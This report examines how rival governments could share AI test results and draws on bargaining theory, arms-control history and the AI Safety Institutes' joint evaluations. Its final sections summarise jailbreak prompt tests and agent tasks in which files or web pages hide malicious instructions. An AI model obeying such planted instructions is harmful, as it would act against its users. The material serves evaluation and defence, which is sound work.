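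However, A needs to know exactly what B has given up. Delaying a public release costs a company revenue, but an intelligence service loses nothing if it can keep using the model in secret. A hostile government might prefer the delay, since it would keep the model away from foreign defenders. The delay is much better evidence of peaceful aims if B also stops its own agencies from using the model and lets A confirm this. It is weaker evidence if the company acted alone, because A then learns about the company's caution rather than the government's.

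Rosato's argument and this example can both be right, because evidence can be informative but still too unreliable to risk a country's survival on. With the payoffs in the earlier example of an AI race, restraint made sense for a state that was at least two-thirds sure its rival was peaceful, so 75% confidence was enough. If being exploited would be catastrophic, the state might need to be 92% sure. To move from 50% to 92%, A would have to see an act that peaceful states were almost 12 times as likely to take as hostile ones. Few acts around a test are likely to differ that much between peaceful and hostile states.

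### Why states have reason to mislead

Governments could in principle end much of this uncertainty by telling each other what they know. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they don't, even when silence could lead to a war both would rather avoid. War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there should always be some bargain that both prefer to fighting.

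Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. A expects 50 from war and B expects 30, so any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. But suppose B puts A's chance of winning at only 35%. B now expects 55 from war, so it will concede no more than 45. A won't accept less than 50, so they fight.

A could try to prevent this by telling B how strong it is. But a weaker A, with a true chance of 35%, would want B to believe the same thing, because it would then get a better deal. B knows this and discounts what A says. In Fearon's explanation, states hold private information about their strength and resolve, and they also have incentives to misrepresent it. If A had no reason to exaggerate, its private information would do little harm, because A could share it.

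States can also have a reason to understate their strength. Coe and Vaynman cite research by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev, which found that a state may hide its military strength, even if this leads to war, because a rival that knew about it would take effective countermeasures. States are probably strongly tempted to hide what their AI can do when it is used to attack computer networks. A state could prove that its model can break into a rival's air defences by doing so, but the rival would then repair the flaw, and the state would lose the advantage it wanted the rival to respect.

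A government that publishes a test result might exaggerate the model's abilities in order to attract investment or deter an attack, or understate them to avoid provoking a race. A rival can't easily tell which motive applies, so it may doubt a low score as much as a high one.

### When openness is both necessary and dangerous

A state could inspect a rival instead of relying on its word, and enough access should expose any cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to such inspections for weapons because of a *transparency-security trade-off*, in which enough openness to prove that a state is complying may also expose weaknesses that a rival can use.

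In their model, A makes peaceful offers to B or takes some costly action against it, such as sanctions, an arms build-up or an attack. B can arm in secret and can choose whether to admit inspectors. An agreement gives B better terms if it doesn't arm, and A withdraws those terms if it catches B cheating. To keep B honest, the chance of detection has to satisfy this condition:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

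Here τ is the chance that A detects B's secret programme in a given period, and λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in that period. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which limits the reward A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught and punished it, k is the cost of trying to build it, and δ is how much each side values the next period relative to this one. The left side is what B risks losing by cheating, since A finds out either by detecting the programme or by seeing it succeed. The right side is B's temptation to cheat.

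Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The temptation is then 3.5, and A needs at least a 32% chance of detecting B's cheating in each period. If B can build the weapon faster, so that λ is 0.2, the minimum rises to 86%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the *transparency requirement*. Anything that makes cheating quicker or more valuable raises it. They add that the requirement is harder to meet when a weapon resembles civilian technology, and that cyber weapons, for example, are harder to limit than warships.

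There is also a maximum level of openness, the *security requirement*. As inspectors see more, A learns things that would help it in a war, and eventually it would do better to break the agreement and use them. In a simplified example, suppose that A's spies alone give it a 10% chance of detecting a violation, and that A would break the agreement once it held information with a military value above 12. If inspections give A 2 points of such information for every 10 percentage points they add to the chance of detection, B can safely accept up to 70%. A needs only 32%, so any level between the two would satisfy both sides. If inspections give A 6 points instead, B can accept only 30%. No level of openness then satisfies both sides, so there is no agreement, even though both would have been better off with one.

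Coe and Vaynman also prove that without the trade-off, states would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, and inspections would never need to be perfect. A state that simply wants to avoid an arms race would have no reason to refuse inspectors who could learn only whether it was complying.

Coe and Vaynman's proof assumes that inspectors with access to every place at any time would be certain to detect cheating, which may not hold for AI. A state can't hide a warship from such inspectors, but a copy of an AI model is a file, and the inspectors would have to establish that no copy existed anywhere they hadn't looked. Even a state with no other secrets to protect might then be unable to reach the minimum level of openness.

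The model is also about agreements that limit weapons, whereas the Network and the UN panel impose no limits. A state that reveals the same secrets through a voluntary exchange takes the same risks without saving the cost of an arms race. It should therefore be willing to share only information that carries very little risk, which fits the Network's focus on testing methods.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

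Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three arms races, beginning with the one between Iraq and the United States from 1990 to 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside, because Iraq had hidden weapons work successfully before. Most of its biological weapons programme came to light only years after the Gulf War, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

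Only very intrusive inspections could have settled the matter. But the United States was also helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The security office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed to search where he lived. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, senior officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime.

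Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as evidence that it had weapons to hide. This reasoning would have been sound if innocent states rarely refused inspections. Suppose an innocent government refuses 10% of the time and a guilty one 90% of the time. A refusal should then lower the belief that a government is innocent from 50% to 10%. But if an innocent government that feared a coup would refuse 80% of the time, the same refusal should lower the belief only to 47%. The United States missed how much Saddam feared for his own safety, so it treated his obstruction as much stronger evidence of weapons than it was.

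Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that the main difficulty was convincing Baghdad that the United States would ever lift sanctions, whatever Iraq disclosed. Both explanations could be true, since Iraq had reason to think that openness would endanger the regime and also that it would not end the sanctions.

Between the two world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them without inspections. Aircraft were harder to track because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, and the Allies' supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown inspections could work.

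Britain resisted inspection because inspectors would have seen how weak it was. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a level that was acceptable only while other countries didn't know about it, and the First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and the French would have had reason to doubt that promise if they had seen how low the stocks were.

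The third case is the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report recognised that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without entering its territory.

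Satellites could not keep track of the smaller missiles the superpowers moved around on launchers. When talks on these missiles began in 1980, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, the United States proposed inspecting a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but both governments judged the inspections sufficient and signed a treaty banning the missiles in 1987.

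The evidence from these cases is mostly what officials said and wrote, and officials can cite security when they have other motives. By the late 1980s, Soviet political leaders had concluded that their own military opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. A company or ministry that calls an AI test result too sensitive to share could be doing the same. Coe and Vaynman write that the three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But that figure covers everything the rivals spent, and nobody knows how much they would have saved if inspections had been safe.

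### Which AI information is most sensitive

The trade-off is much milder for some kinds of AI information than for others. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes rules for what the British and American institutes should share with the Network. She asks whether a piece of information belongs to a company, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or harm national security. She uses the answers to sort information into three groups: share by default, decide case by case, or withhold by default, perhaps with exceptions for trusted allies.

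*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, examines four dangers of cooperation between governments that distrust each other. Joint work could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival an opening for sabotage, such as planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They judge that rivals could cooperate most easily on research into ways to verify claims about AI systems and on writing shared protocols, including standards for reporting incidents. They consider shared infrastructure and evaluations harder, though not hopeless.

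| Information | Thurnherr, for friendly institutes | Bucknall and colleagues, for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of an incident, standards for testing | Share by default | Among the easier areas |
| General software for running tests | Share by default | Little risk of exposing secrets |
| Scores of a released model | Case by case | Scores not ranked, but testing for bias is safer than testing for hacking |
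| Scores of an unreleased model | Withhold by default | Not ranked |
| Test questions | Case by case, as part of detailed methods | Could guide a rival that wants to build the tested ability |
| Elicitation methods | Case by case, as part of detailed methods | Particularly sensitive |
| Security weaknesses | Withhold detailed reports of attacks on AI companies | Sensitive if they expose a country's infrastructure |
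| Model weights | Withhold by default | Share standards for protecting weights, not the weights |

Scores are the simplest item to share, but how much they reveal depends heavily on timing. Once a company has released a model, rivals can often test it themselves, so they learn less from the official score. Before release, they can learn from the score how far ahead the company is and how soon the advantage will reach the market. Thurnherr also warns that a leaked result can point a competitor towards a line of research it hadn't thought promising.

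A second weakness of test questions is that they can lose their value once a developer has them. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Good questions about a dangerous skill can also help a government develop it. A government trying to build a model that designs pathogens, for example, could use them to check after every change whether the model had improved.

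Elicitation methods are more sensitive still, since a rival can apply them directly to its own models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. A tester who discovers such a method has measured the model better, but has also found a way to make other models more capable. How much a state loses by sharing the method depends on the gap between it and its rival. A rival with equally skilled testers may already know the method, while one that is behind could gain months.

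Security weaknesses include flaws in AI companies' defenses and flaws that AI models find in other software. Thurnherr would withhold detailed reports of attacks on AI companies because they could help a thief steal a model, though she thinks less detailed reports might be safe to share. Neither publication ranks the flaws that a model finds in software used around the world. If state A tells state B about such a flaw, both can fix it, but A gives up a means of attacking B and may show B how good A's models are at finding these flaws.

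Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the most sensitive item. Anyone who has them can run the model and may be able to remove its safeguards. Disclosing them means handing over the capability itself, so even close allies have reason to hesitate. Governments can still agree on how to protect weights, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing common standards without revealing any particular company's defences.

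These rankings are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and Thurnherr marks many of the risks and benefits as unclear. She expects the framework to need frequent changes, for example if governments gain the power to compel companies to share information. Her rules are designed for sharing among partners in the Network, and they are meant to keep sensitive information from rivals. An item that she would decide case by case for the Network would therefore presumably be harder to share with a rival.

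By Kydd's reasoning, the items a state loses least by sharing are also the weakest evidence of its intentions. Revealing a serious flaw that the state could have used in an attack would be better evidence, but its rival can't know how many other flaws the state has kept secret. Governments therefore have the most reason to refuse the exchanges that are most likely to change a rival's mind.

### When accurate news raises fear

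A government can share information safely and truthfully and still make its rival more afraid, for instance when a test shows that the gap between them is closing. Suppose A and B again dispute something worth 100. A would have an 80% chance of winning a confrontation, in which each side would lose 15 whatever the outcome, so A can expect 65 from confronting B now. If A believes its lead will last, it expects to keep about 80 through peaceful bargaining and has no reason to confront B.

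A joint test then shows that B will soon catch up. Once it does, A can expect only about 50 from bargaining. If a confrontation now would settle the dispute permanently, and A ignores what it would collect in the meantime, A would prefer the 65 it expects from confrontation to the 50 it expects from waiting. B can promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but A has no way to hold B to that promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. More openness about capabilities wouldn't solve it, because both sides already agree on the facts.

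News of a large lead can frighten the state that is behind. If a test shows that A is two years ahead, B may decide that being exploited would do it far more harm than it had thought. As in the earlier example, B might then need to be 92% sure it could trust A before holding back, rather than two-thirds sure. Its trust in A hasn't changed, but it has stronger reasons to race, steal A's models or look for allies.

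The same test might reassure A, because A learns that it is safer than it thought. B could also decide that it can't win a race and ask for an agreement instead. The effect of accurate results therefore depends on what each side believed beforehand and what it can do about them, and the testers control neither.

Governments can't avoid the problem by agreeing to share only reassuring results. If each is allowed to withhold results that would alarm the other, each will wonder what a missing result contained. A missing result will be more alarming the more regularly they have shared good news.

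## What earlier exchanges of military information achieved

Governments have exchanged military information for two centuries, both with allies and with states they expected to fight. Historians cannot easily measure how often this reassured anyone, because they have to work out what officials believed before and after receiving the information.

### When new information calmed fears

*Promoting Peace with Information* (Lindley, 2006) examines the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers began meeting in 1814 to manage crises together. It also examines four UN peacekeeping operations, in Cyprus, the Golan Heights between Israel and Syria, Namibia and Cambodia.

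Lindley set out what each effect of information would look like in the historical record. If information calms fears, for example, officials should see a threat as less serious after they receive new facts, and their earlier assessments should turn out to have been guesses. He then traced the course of each crisis and asked whether new information explained its turning points. He rated each effect from failure to strong, where "strong" means that the outcome would have been hard to reach without the forum or the peacekeepers. The ratings are his own judgement, but he gives the evidence for each.

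He rated the Concert weak at calming fears. The only evidence he found was a remark by Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, about meetings reducing prejudice. The Concert did help governments threaten each other more efficiently. In late 1814, Russia was occupying Poland and backing Prussia's claim to Saxony, and a Prussian minister said that resisting the claim would amount to declaring war. On 3 January 1815, Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia, and Castlereagh told the Tsar about it the next day. Russia then made Prussia back down. The news prevented a miscalculation, but there is little sign that it increased trust.

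In Cyprus, the rules let each side repair its fortifications along the buffer zone but not strengthen them. Peacekeepers could report that building work was only a repair, but each side suspected the other so deeply that the report might have no effect. On the Golan Heights, Israel and Syria already had good intelligence about each other, so UN inspectors could add little.

Information had much more effect in Namibia and Cambodia, where people had few reliable sources of news. Before Cambodia's 1993 election, some voters believed that the pencils in the polling booths contained radio beacons that would reveal their votes to satellites. The UN answered such rumours with radio broadcasts, town meetings and puppet shows, and turnout reached 90%. But the Khmer Rouge, which had ruled the country in the 1970s, did not believe UN reports that Vietnamese forces had left.

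Lindley concludes that information calms fears only in a fairly narrow range of cases, when the fears are mistaken but not too deeply rooted and the adversaries have few other ways to learn the facts. The United States and China probably fall outside this range, since they have long-standing suspicions and large intelligence services. However, spies may find an AI model's abilities harder to observe than troops on the Golan Heights, in which case an exchange would add more to what each side knows.

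Lindley found few cases in which more information did lasting harm. One exception was Henry Kissinger's mediation between Syria and Israel, in which he filtered and slowed the messages between the two governments. Lindley thinks this almost certainly helped to avoid deadlock.

### Why some states report honestly

Peacekeepers gather their own information, but most exchanges depend on what governments report about themselves. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell studied reporting under treaties against oil pollution from ships. Governments had promised to send an international secretariat yearly reports on how they enforced the rules, but many didn't. Some of these same governments did keep a shared European database of ship inspections up to date, because it showed their port authorities which arriving ships another port had recently checked.

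Mitchell found more broadly that states report more fully when they can use the results themselves and when an honest report doesn't expose them to punishment. A system built to catch violators discourages them from reporting fully, so it needs information from other sources.

That source may be the victims of a violation. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) notes that many treaty organisations have no mandate to monitor compliance. Who detects a violation depends largely on whether it has victims who can easily notice it, and on whether their governments share their interest in exposing it. For example, exporters notice an illegal tariff at once, but a secret weapons laboratory may have no victims until someone uses the weapon.

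### The Vienna Document before the invasion of Ukraine

At the end of the Cold War, European states built one of the most thorough exchanges of military data. The Vienna Document, which they first adopted in 1990, is a politically binding agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). According to the Russian state news agency TASS, these states exchange information every year about their armed forces, main weapon systems, defence plans and military budgets. They can also inspect one another and demand an explanation when they notice unusual military activity.

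Most states comply. Fifty had supplied their information by February 2023, four of them late, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023). High compliance doesn't prove that the exchange achieves much, because the agreement may require little that peaceful states would want to hide.

Ukraine used the procedure for unusual activity in April 2021, when Russian forces gathered near Ukraine's border. Russia replied that it was not obliged to explain. The European Union's members drafted recommendations for Russia, which never followed them, according to Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*. In early 2022, Russia stopped accepting verification visits, citing COVID-19.

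Ukraine invoked the procedure again on 11 February 2022. Russia denied that it was doing anything unusual and refused to attend the joint meeting that followed on 18 February. At that meeting, six days before Russia invaded, the United States estimated that Russia probably had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January, according to *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (2022), which the American mission to the OSCE published.

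The procedure gave Russia a chance to reassure its neighbours, which it declined. But this refusal was weaker evidence of an attack than it looks in hindsight, because Russia had also refused in April 2021 and did not invade that spring. The alarming new information, the troop estimate, came from American intelligence rather than the exchange. States often withhold such intelligence to protect its sources, but Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that an international body able to keep secrets can help, because states can give it evidence they would not publish.

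The exchange then broke down. The Czech Republic stopped applying the agreement to Russia in July 2022, and Ukraine announced in November that it would not hand over its data. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) reports that Russia withheld its information for 2023. A Russian official told TASS that other countries had not met their obligations and that Ukraine's military might use the data. The second reason reflects the transparency-security trade-off, since a list of units and their locations could help an enemy choose targets.

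Signs of decline had appeared earlier. The OSCE's members are supposed to reissue the document every five years, but SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that they have not updated it since 2011.

### Open Skies

In July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet Union refused, seeing the plan as Western espionage. It hid far more of its military activity than the United States did, so it expected to lose more from the flights. In 1992, after the Cold War, members of NATO and states of the former Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty, which permitted such flights with sensors of limited quality. The inspected state received 72 hours' notice, and every member could obtain the pictures.

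An American official who helped to run the flights told Lindley that they were meant to reveal national intentions, such as the mass movement of an army, rather than secrets. But Lindley found it very hard to document a case in which the multilateral flights had changed anyone's assessment of a threat. The United States left the treaty in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, so treaty flights over Russia had ended before the final build-up around Ukraine.

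The clearest success Lindley describes is a smaller agreement between Hungary and Romania. The two countries had long disputed Transylvania, a Romanian region with a large Hungarian population. In March 1990, almost 20,000 people fought in ethnic clashes in the town of Tirgu Mures. That July, Romania proposed that the two countries allow flights over each other's territory, and in February 1991 negotiators agreed on the main points in three days. Each country could make four flights a year. The Hungarian negotiator later claimed that the flights had "enormous" effects, and press coverage of them was enthusiastic.

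A negotiator is hardly a neutral judge of his own treaty. Lindley thinks that eight flights a year provided the appearance of transparency as much as actual transparency, though he believes the symbolism helped convince both publics that peace would last. Both governments already wanted calm before the flights began, partly because they hoped to attract foreign investors. The flights may have helped them achieve that calm, but were not the reason they wanted it.

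### Declarations about biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors to check that states obey. Since 1987, its members have instead submitted annual declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories, defensive research, vaccine factories and unusual disease outbreaks.

Participation has risen slowly. CBW Events (2025), a project that follows chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, counts 106 declarations in 2023, the first year with more than 100, and 113 in 2024. The convention has slightly fewer than 190 members, so only about 60% took part in 2024. CBW Events suggests that uncertainty about what the declarations achieve may be one obstacle.

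*BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, draws on 53 interviews to examine the declarations states make under the Biological Weapons Convention. Few states take part, nobody verifies the declarations, and there are doubts about whether they are complete and accurate. Many are closed to the public, and hardly anyone analyses them. A rival seeking reassurance would have to obtain a declaration, study it and decide whether to believe it.

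A declaration may prove very little. The Soviet Union filed declarations in the late 1980s while it ran a vast secret biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A missing declaration also proves little, because about 40% of members don't send one. Many of them are presumably small states with few officials to fill in the forms.

Declarations may still be useful if other evidence can contradict them, because a state that has named its laboratories will find it harder to explain one it left out. The members are discussing stronger arrangements in a working group whose mandate includes both confidence-building and verification, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. However, CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) reports that the group ended its December 2025 session without agreeing on a final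 report.

### Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

The closest precedent for joint AI testing may be the work of seismologists from rival states, who practised taking measurements together. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, which included American and Soviet scientists, to work out how countries could jointly detect underground nuclear explosions. The group designed a system for collecting and comparing data, but left each government to decide whether a recorded event was an earthquake or a nuclear explosion.

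The group tested its ideas in three large trials. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements from about 75 stations, such as the times at which seismic waves arrived. In 1991, 34 countries exchanged recordings of the waves themselves, which let analysts elsewhere check the interpretation. The third trial began in 1995, during negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests, and became the model for the seismic part of the treaty's monitoring network.

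These trials gave negotiators practical evidence about what a network could detect. They didn't make the governments want a ban, since the experts had been meeting for almost 18 years when negotiations began in 1994. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because several states that must ratify it have not. The network operates anyway and detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

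Joint measurement can also settle a technical dispute. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s Washington accused Moscow of probable violations. Many seismologists replied that American officials were overestimating Soviet explosions. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves more efficiently than the rock beneath Nevada, so a smaller bomb at the Soviet site could produce an equally strong signal. In 1988, teams from each country measured an explosion at the other's site, which gave both a common basis for estimating the size of later tests. The treaty entered into force two years later, but relations between the two governments had improved greatly by then, so the measurements can't be the whole explanation.

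### The missile gap

The American fear of a "missile gap" shows that accurate information can correct an exaggerated estimate of a rival's forces even when the rival shares nothing. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence predicted that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting about how quickly his factories produced them. American satellite photographs then helped bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961. The true number was probably four, and the United States was well ahead.

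Lindley treats the episode as a clear example of uncertainty making an arms race worse. He also cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who credits satellites with helping to prevent similar panics later. But American officials had learned that their rival was weaker than they had thought, not that it was friendly. The United States still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built enough missiles to catch up by about 1970.

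The correction may also have alarmed the Soviet Union. In October 1961, an American defence official publicly described how far ahead the United States was, so Khrushchev could no longer benefit from his bluff. A year later he sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for this weakness.

### Whether sharing causes trust

Governments tend to share more when their relations are already improving. The Soviet Union rejected Open Skies in 1955, but Russia signed a similar treaty in 1992, when it feared the United States much less. The order of events suggests that trust led to openness, although a comparison of only those two dates might suggest that openness led to trust.

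Comparing rival states that exchange military information with those that don't can be misleading. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rival states, and relations are warming in 50 of them for reasons unrelated to information exchange. Forty of the warming pairs start an exchange, but only ten of the others do. Mistrust falls in 80% of the warming pairs and 20% of the others, whether or not they exchange anything. It therefore falls in 34 of the 50 pairs with an exchange and 16 of the 50 without one. Exchanges seem to double the chance that mistrust falls, even though they have no effect.

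American and Soviet arms control partly fits this pattern. By 1978, a joint commission had resolved six of the eight American complaints about compliance with earlier agreements. Relations deteriorated anyway, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended hopes that the Senate would ratify the next treaty. In 2002, when tension was low, the United States and Russia agreed to cut their nuclear warheads without provisions for verification. Lindley concludes that such agreements are as much a result of political relations as a cause.

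A better study would compare pairs of rival states whose relations were equally good and moving in the same direction before some pairs, but not others, began exchanging military information for reasons unrelated to trust. For example, an outside power might impose inspectors on one pair but not another. Researchers would also need to know what each government believed about the other's intentions before and after, perhaps from declassified threat assessments.

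Lindley's study makes part of this comparison by contrasting the Concert's first crisis with the partition of Poland in 1772, which involved similar stakes and many of the same powers but no forum. But much else had changed in the more than 40 years between them, which included the Napoleonic Wars. His peacekeeping cases help in another way, because the UN went in largely under pressure from outside powers. In Cyprus, the two communities were fighting shortly before the UN force arrived in 1964, so improving relations can't explain its presence. The force's reports calmed few fears. The UN also entered Cambodia partly because of outside pressure, and it calmed many fears there, but mostly those of voters rather than the armed factions' leaders' fears of one another.

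Laboratory experiments such as Yoder and Haynes's can assign conditions at random, but only to people playing a game. Statistical studies of real states have mostly looked at other subjects. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, found that reporting under the UN convention against torture affected how widespread torture was. They point to domestic groups and journalists, who can use the reports to put pressure on their own government. Their finding is evidence that reporting can change a state's conduct, but not that it makes a rival more trusting. None of these studies directly tests whether sharing military information reduces mistrust between real states, so the claim depends mainly on individual cases and theory.

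### From missiles to models

Missiles suit this kind of exchange unusually well because they are large and take years to build in quantity, and because both sides agree on what counts as one. A photograph of a missile field is still useful months later. AI capability has no agreed unit, and a developer can improve a model without building anything a satellite could see. An annual declaration modelled on the Vienna Document could be out of date by the time other states read it. Governments could count data centres and chips instead, but rivals would learn roughly how much computing a state could do, not what its models could do.

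AI institutes could follow the seismologists' method: run repeated trials before any treaty exists, learn where their measurements disagree, and leave each government to draw its own conclusions. But seismic waves cross borders, so a state could check a rival's data against recordings from its own stations. It has no similar way to check a rival's test of an unreleased AI model, because the developer controls access to the model.

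Dai's point about victims suggests that states may find it easier to keep exchanges about AI incidents honest than exchanges about capabilities. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's computers, the hospital may notice, and its government can check the account it receives from abroad against the evidence at home. Concealing a model's hacking ability harms nobody until someone uses that ability, so other states could read incomplete reports for years without finding a contradiction.

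## How governments test AI models together

AI institutes have mostly avoided the problem of access by testing models whose weights anyone can download. The Network has reported three joint exercises:

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders** | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (hacking) |
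| **Models under test** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four main models, names withheld |
| **Tests** | Public tests of maths, reading and languages | 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, and two hacking tests | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and two hacking tests |

### One model, three scores

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same model on GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. They knew that leading models could already solve almost all of them, but they wanted to find out whether three governments would get the same result when they measured the same thing, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

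The institutes' scores for the model differed at first. Singapore measured 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples before each question. They exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together to find the cause. Their programs had picked out the model's final answer in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

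A gap like this could look like cheating to a rival state. Suppose state A measures 96.4% and state B reports 89.9%, and A was 90% sure beforehand that B reports honestly. If A thinks honest testers would disagree this much only 5% of the time and dishonest ones 50% of the time, its confidence in B's honesty should fall to 47%. But if A has learned from joint tests that honest testers disagree this much 30% of the time, its confidence should fall only to 84%. States that practice together on easy tests can therefore avoid false accusations over harder ones.

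A second gap in the pilot came from differences in prompting rather than faulty code. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the United States scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The American team had spent longer refining its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, while the others gave it basic instructions. None of the scores was wrong, but they measured slightly different things because the institutes had put different amounts of effort into elicitation.

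### Ten languages

In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. They translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (using prompts to get a model to bypass its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and used another AI model to grade the answers. Members then checked the grades in the languages they knew.

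The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially Telugu and Farsi. Reviewers also interpreted answers differently within a single language, despite detailed instructions. A government that can't read Telugu couldn't have noticed the errors on its own, so the partners provided each other with checks they couldn't easily have bought.

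The UK led a separate test of hacking ability. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, and on 13,000 prompts from a benchmark that France had built for internal use. The French benchmark was probably the most sensitive material the institutes exchanged in any of the three exercises. The institutes agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which avoided much of the checking that had slowed the pilot.

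Some institutes relied on outsiders. Australia drew on a university, its national science agency and organisations such as Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). This is a sensible way to find skilled people for a public test, but using outsiders in a test with secret material would increase the number of people who could leak it.

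### The agent exercise, step by step

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as email or a program that runs code, to carry out a task in several steps. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the participants were mainly interested in learning how to test agents, and less in the models' results and capabilities. They labelled the models A to F instead of naming them, which made it hard for readers to rank the models by score.

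They began by choosing risks and models. Singapore's group chose fraud and leaks of sensitive information, partly because criminals already use AI for fraud. It tested Model A, a larger model with closed weights, and Model B, a smaller one with open weights.

Next they had to agree on tasks. Few public tests for agents existed, so they adapted questions written for chatbots, changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and France contributed tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The tools were simulated, so agents couldn't steal real money.

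Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed by refusing. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction that the agent was supposed to ignore. Tasks in a third group were innocent but risky, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

Translation was harder than it had been for chatbot tests because teams had to translate 132 tools as well as 156 tasks into each language. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. The Hindi team also replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with Airtel Money so that the tasks would make sense to Indian users.

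Singapore then ran the tests on Moonshot, an evaluation program, and told the agents to plan their steps and reflect on them. Two other models, C and D, judged the full record of each attempt. Human annotators judged the same records separately, using a main worksheet that omitted the models' verdicts to avoid influencing them. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's annotations of the English results.

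*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Model C disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and Model D in 23 to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. In one case, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

By the human verdicts, Model A passed about 46% of tasks on average and Model B about 23%. Across the nine languages, A ranged from about 33% to 57% and B from 14% to 35%. These are some of the results:

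| Language | Model A passed | Model B passed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.1% | 24.4% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Swahili | 50.6% | 19.9% |
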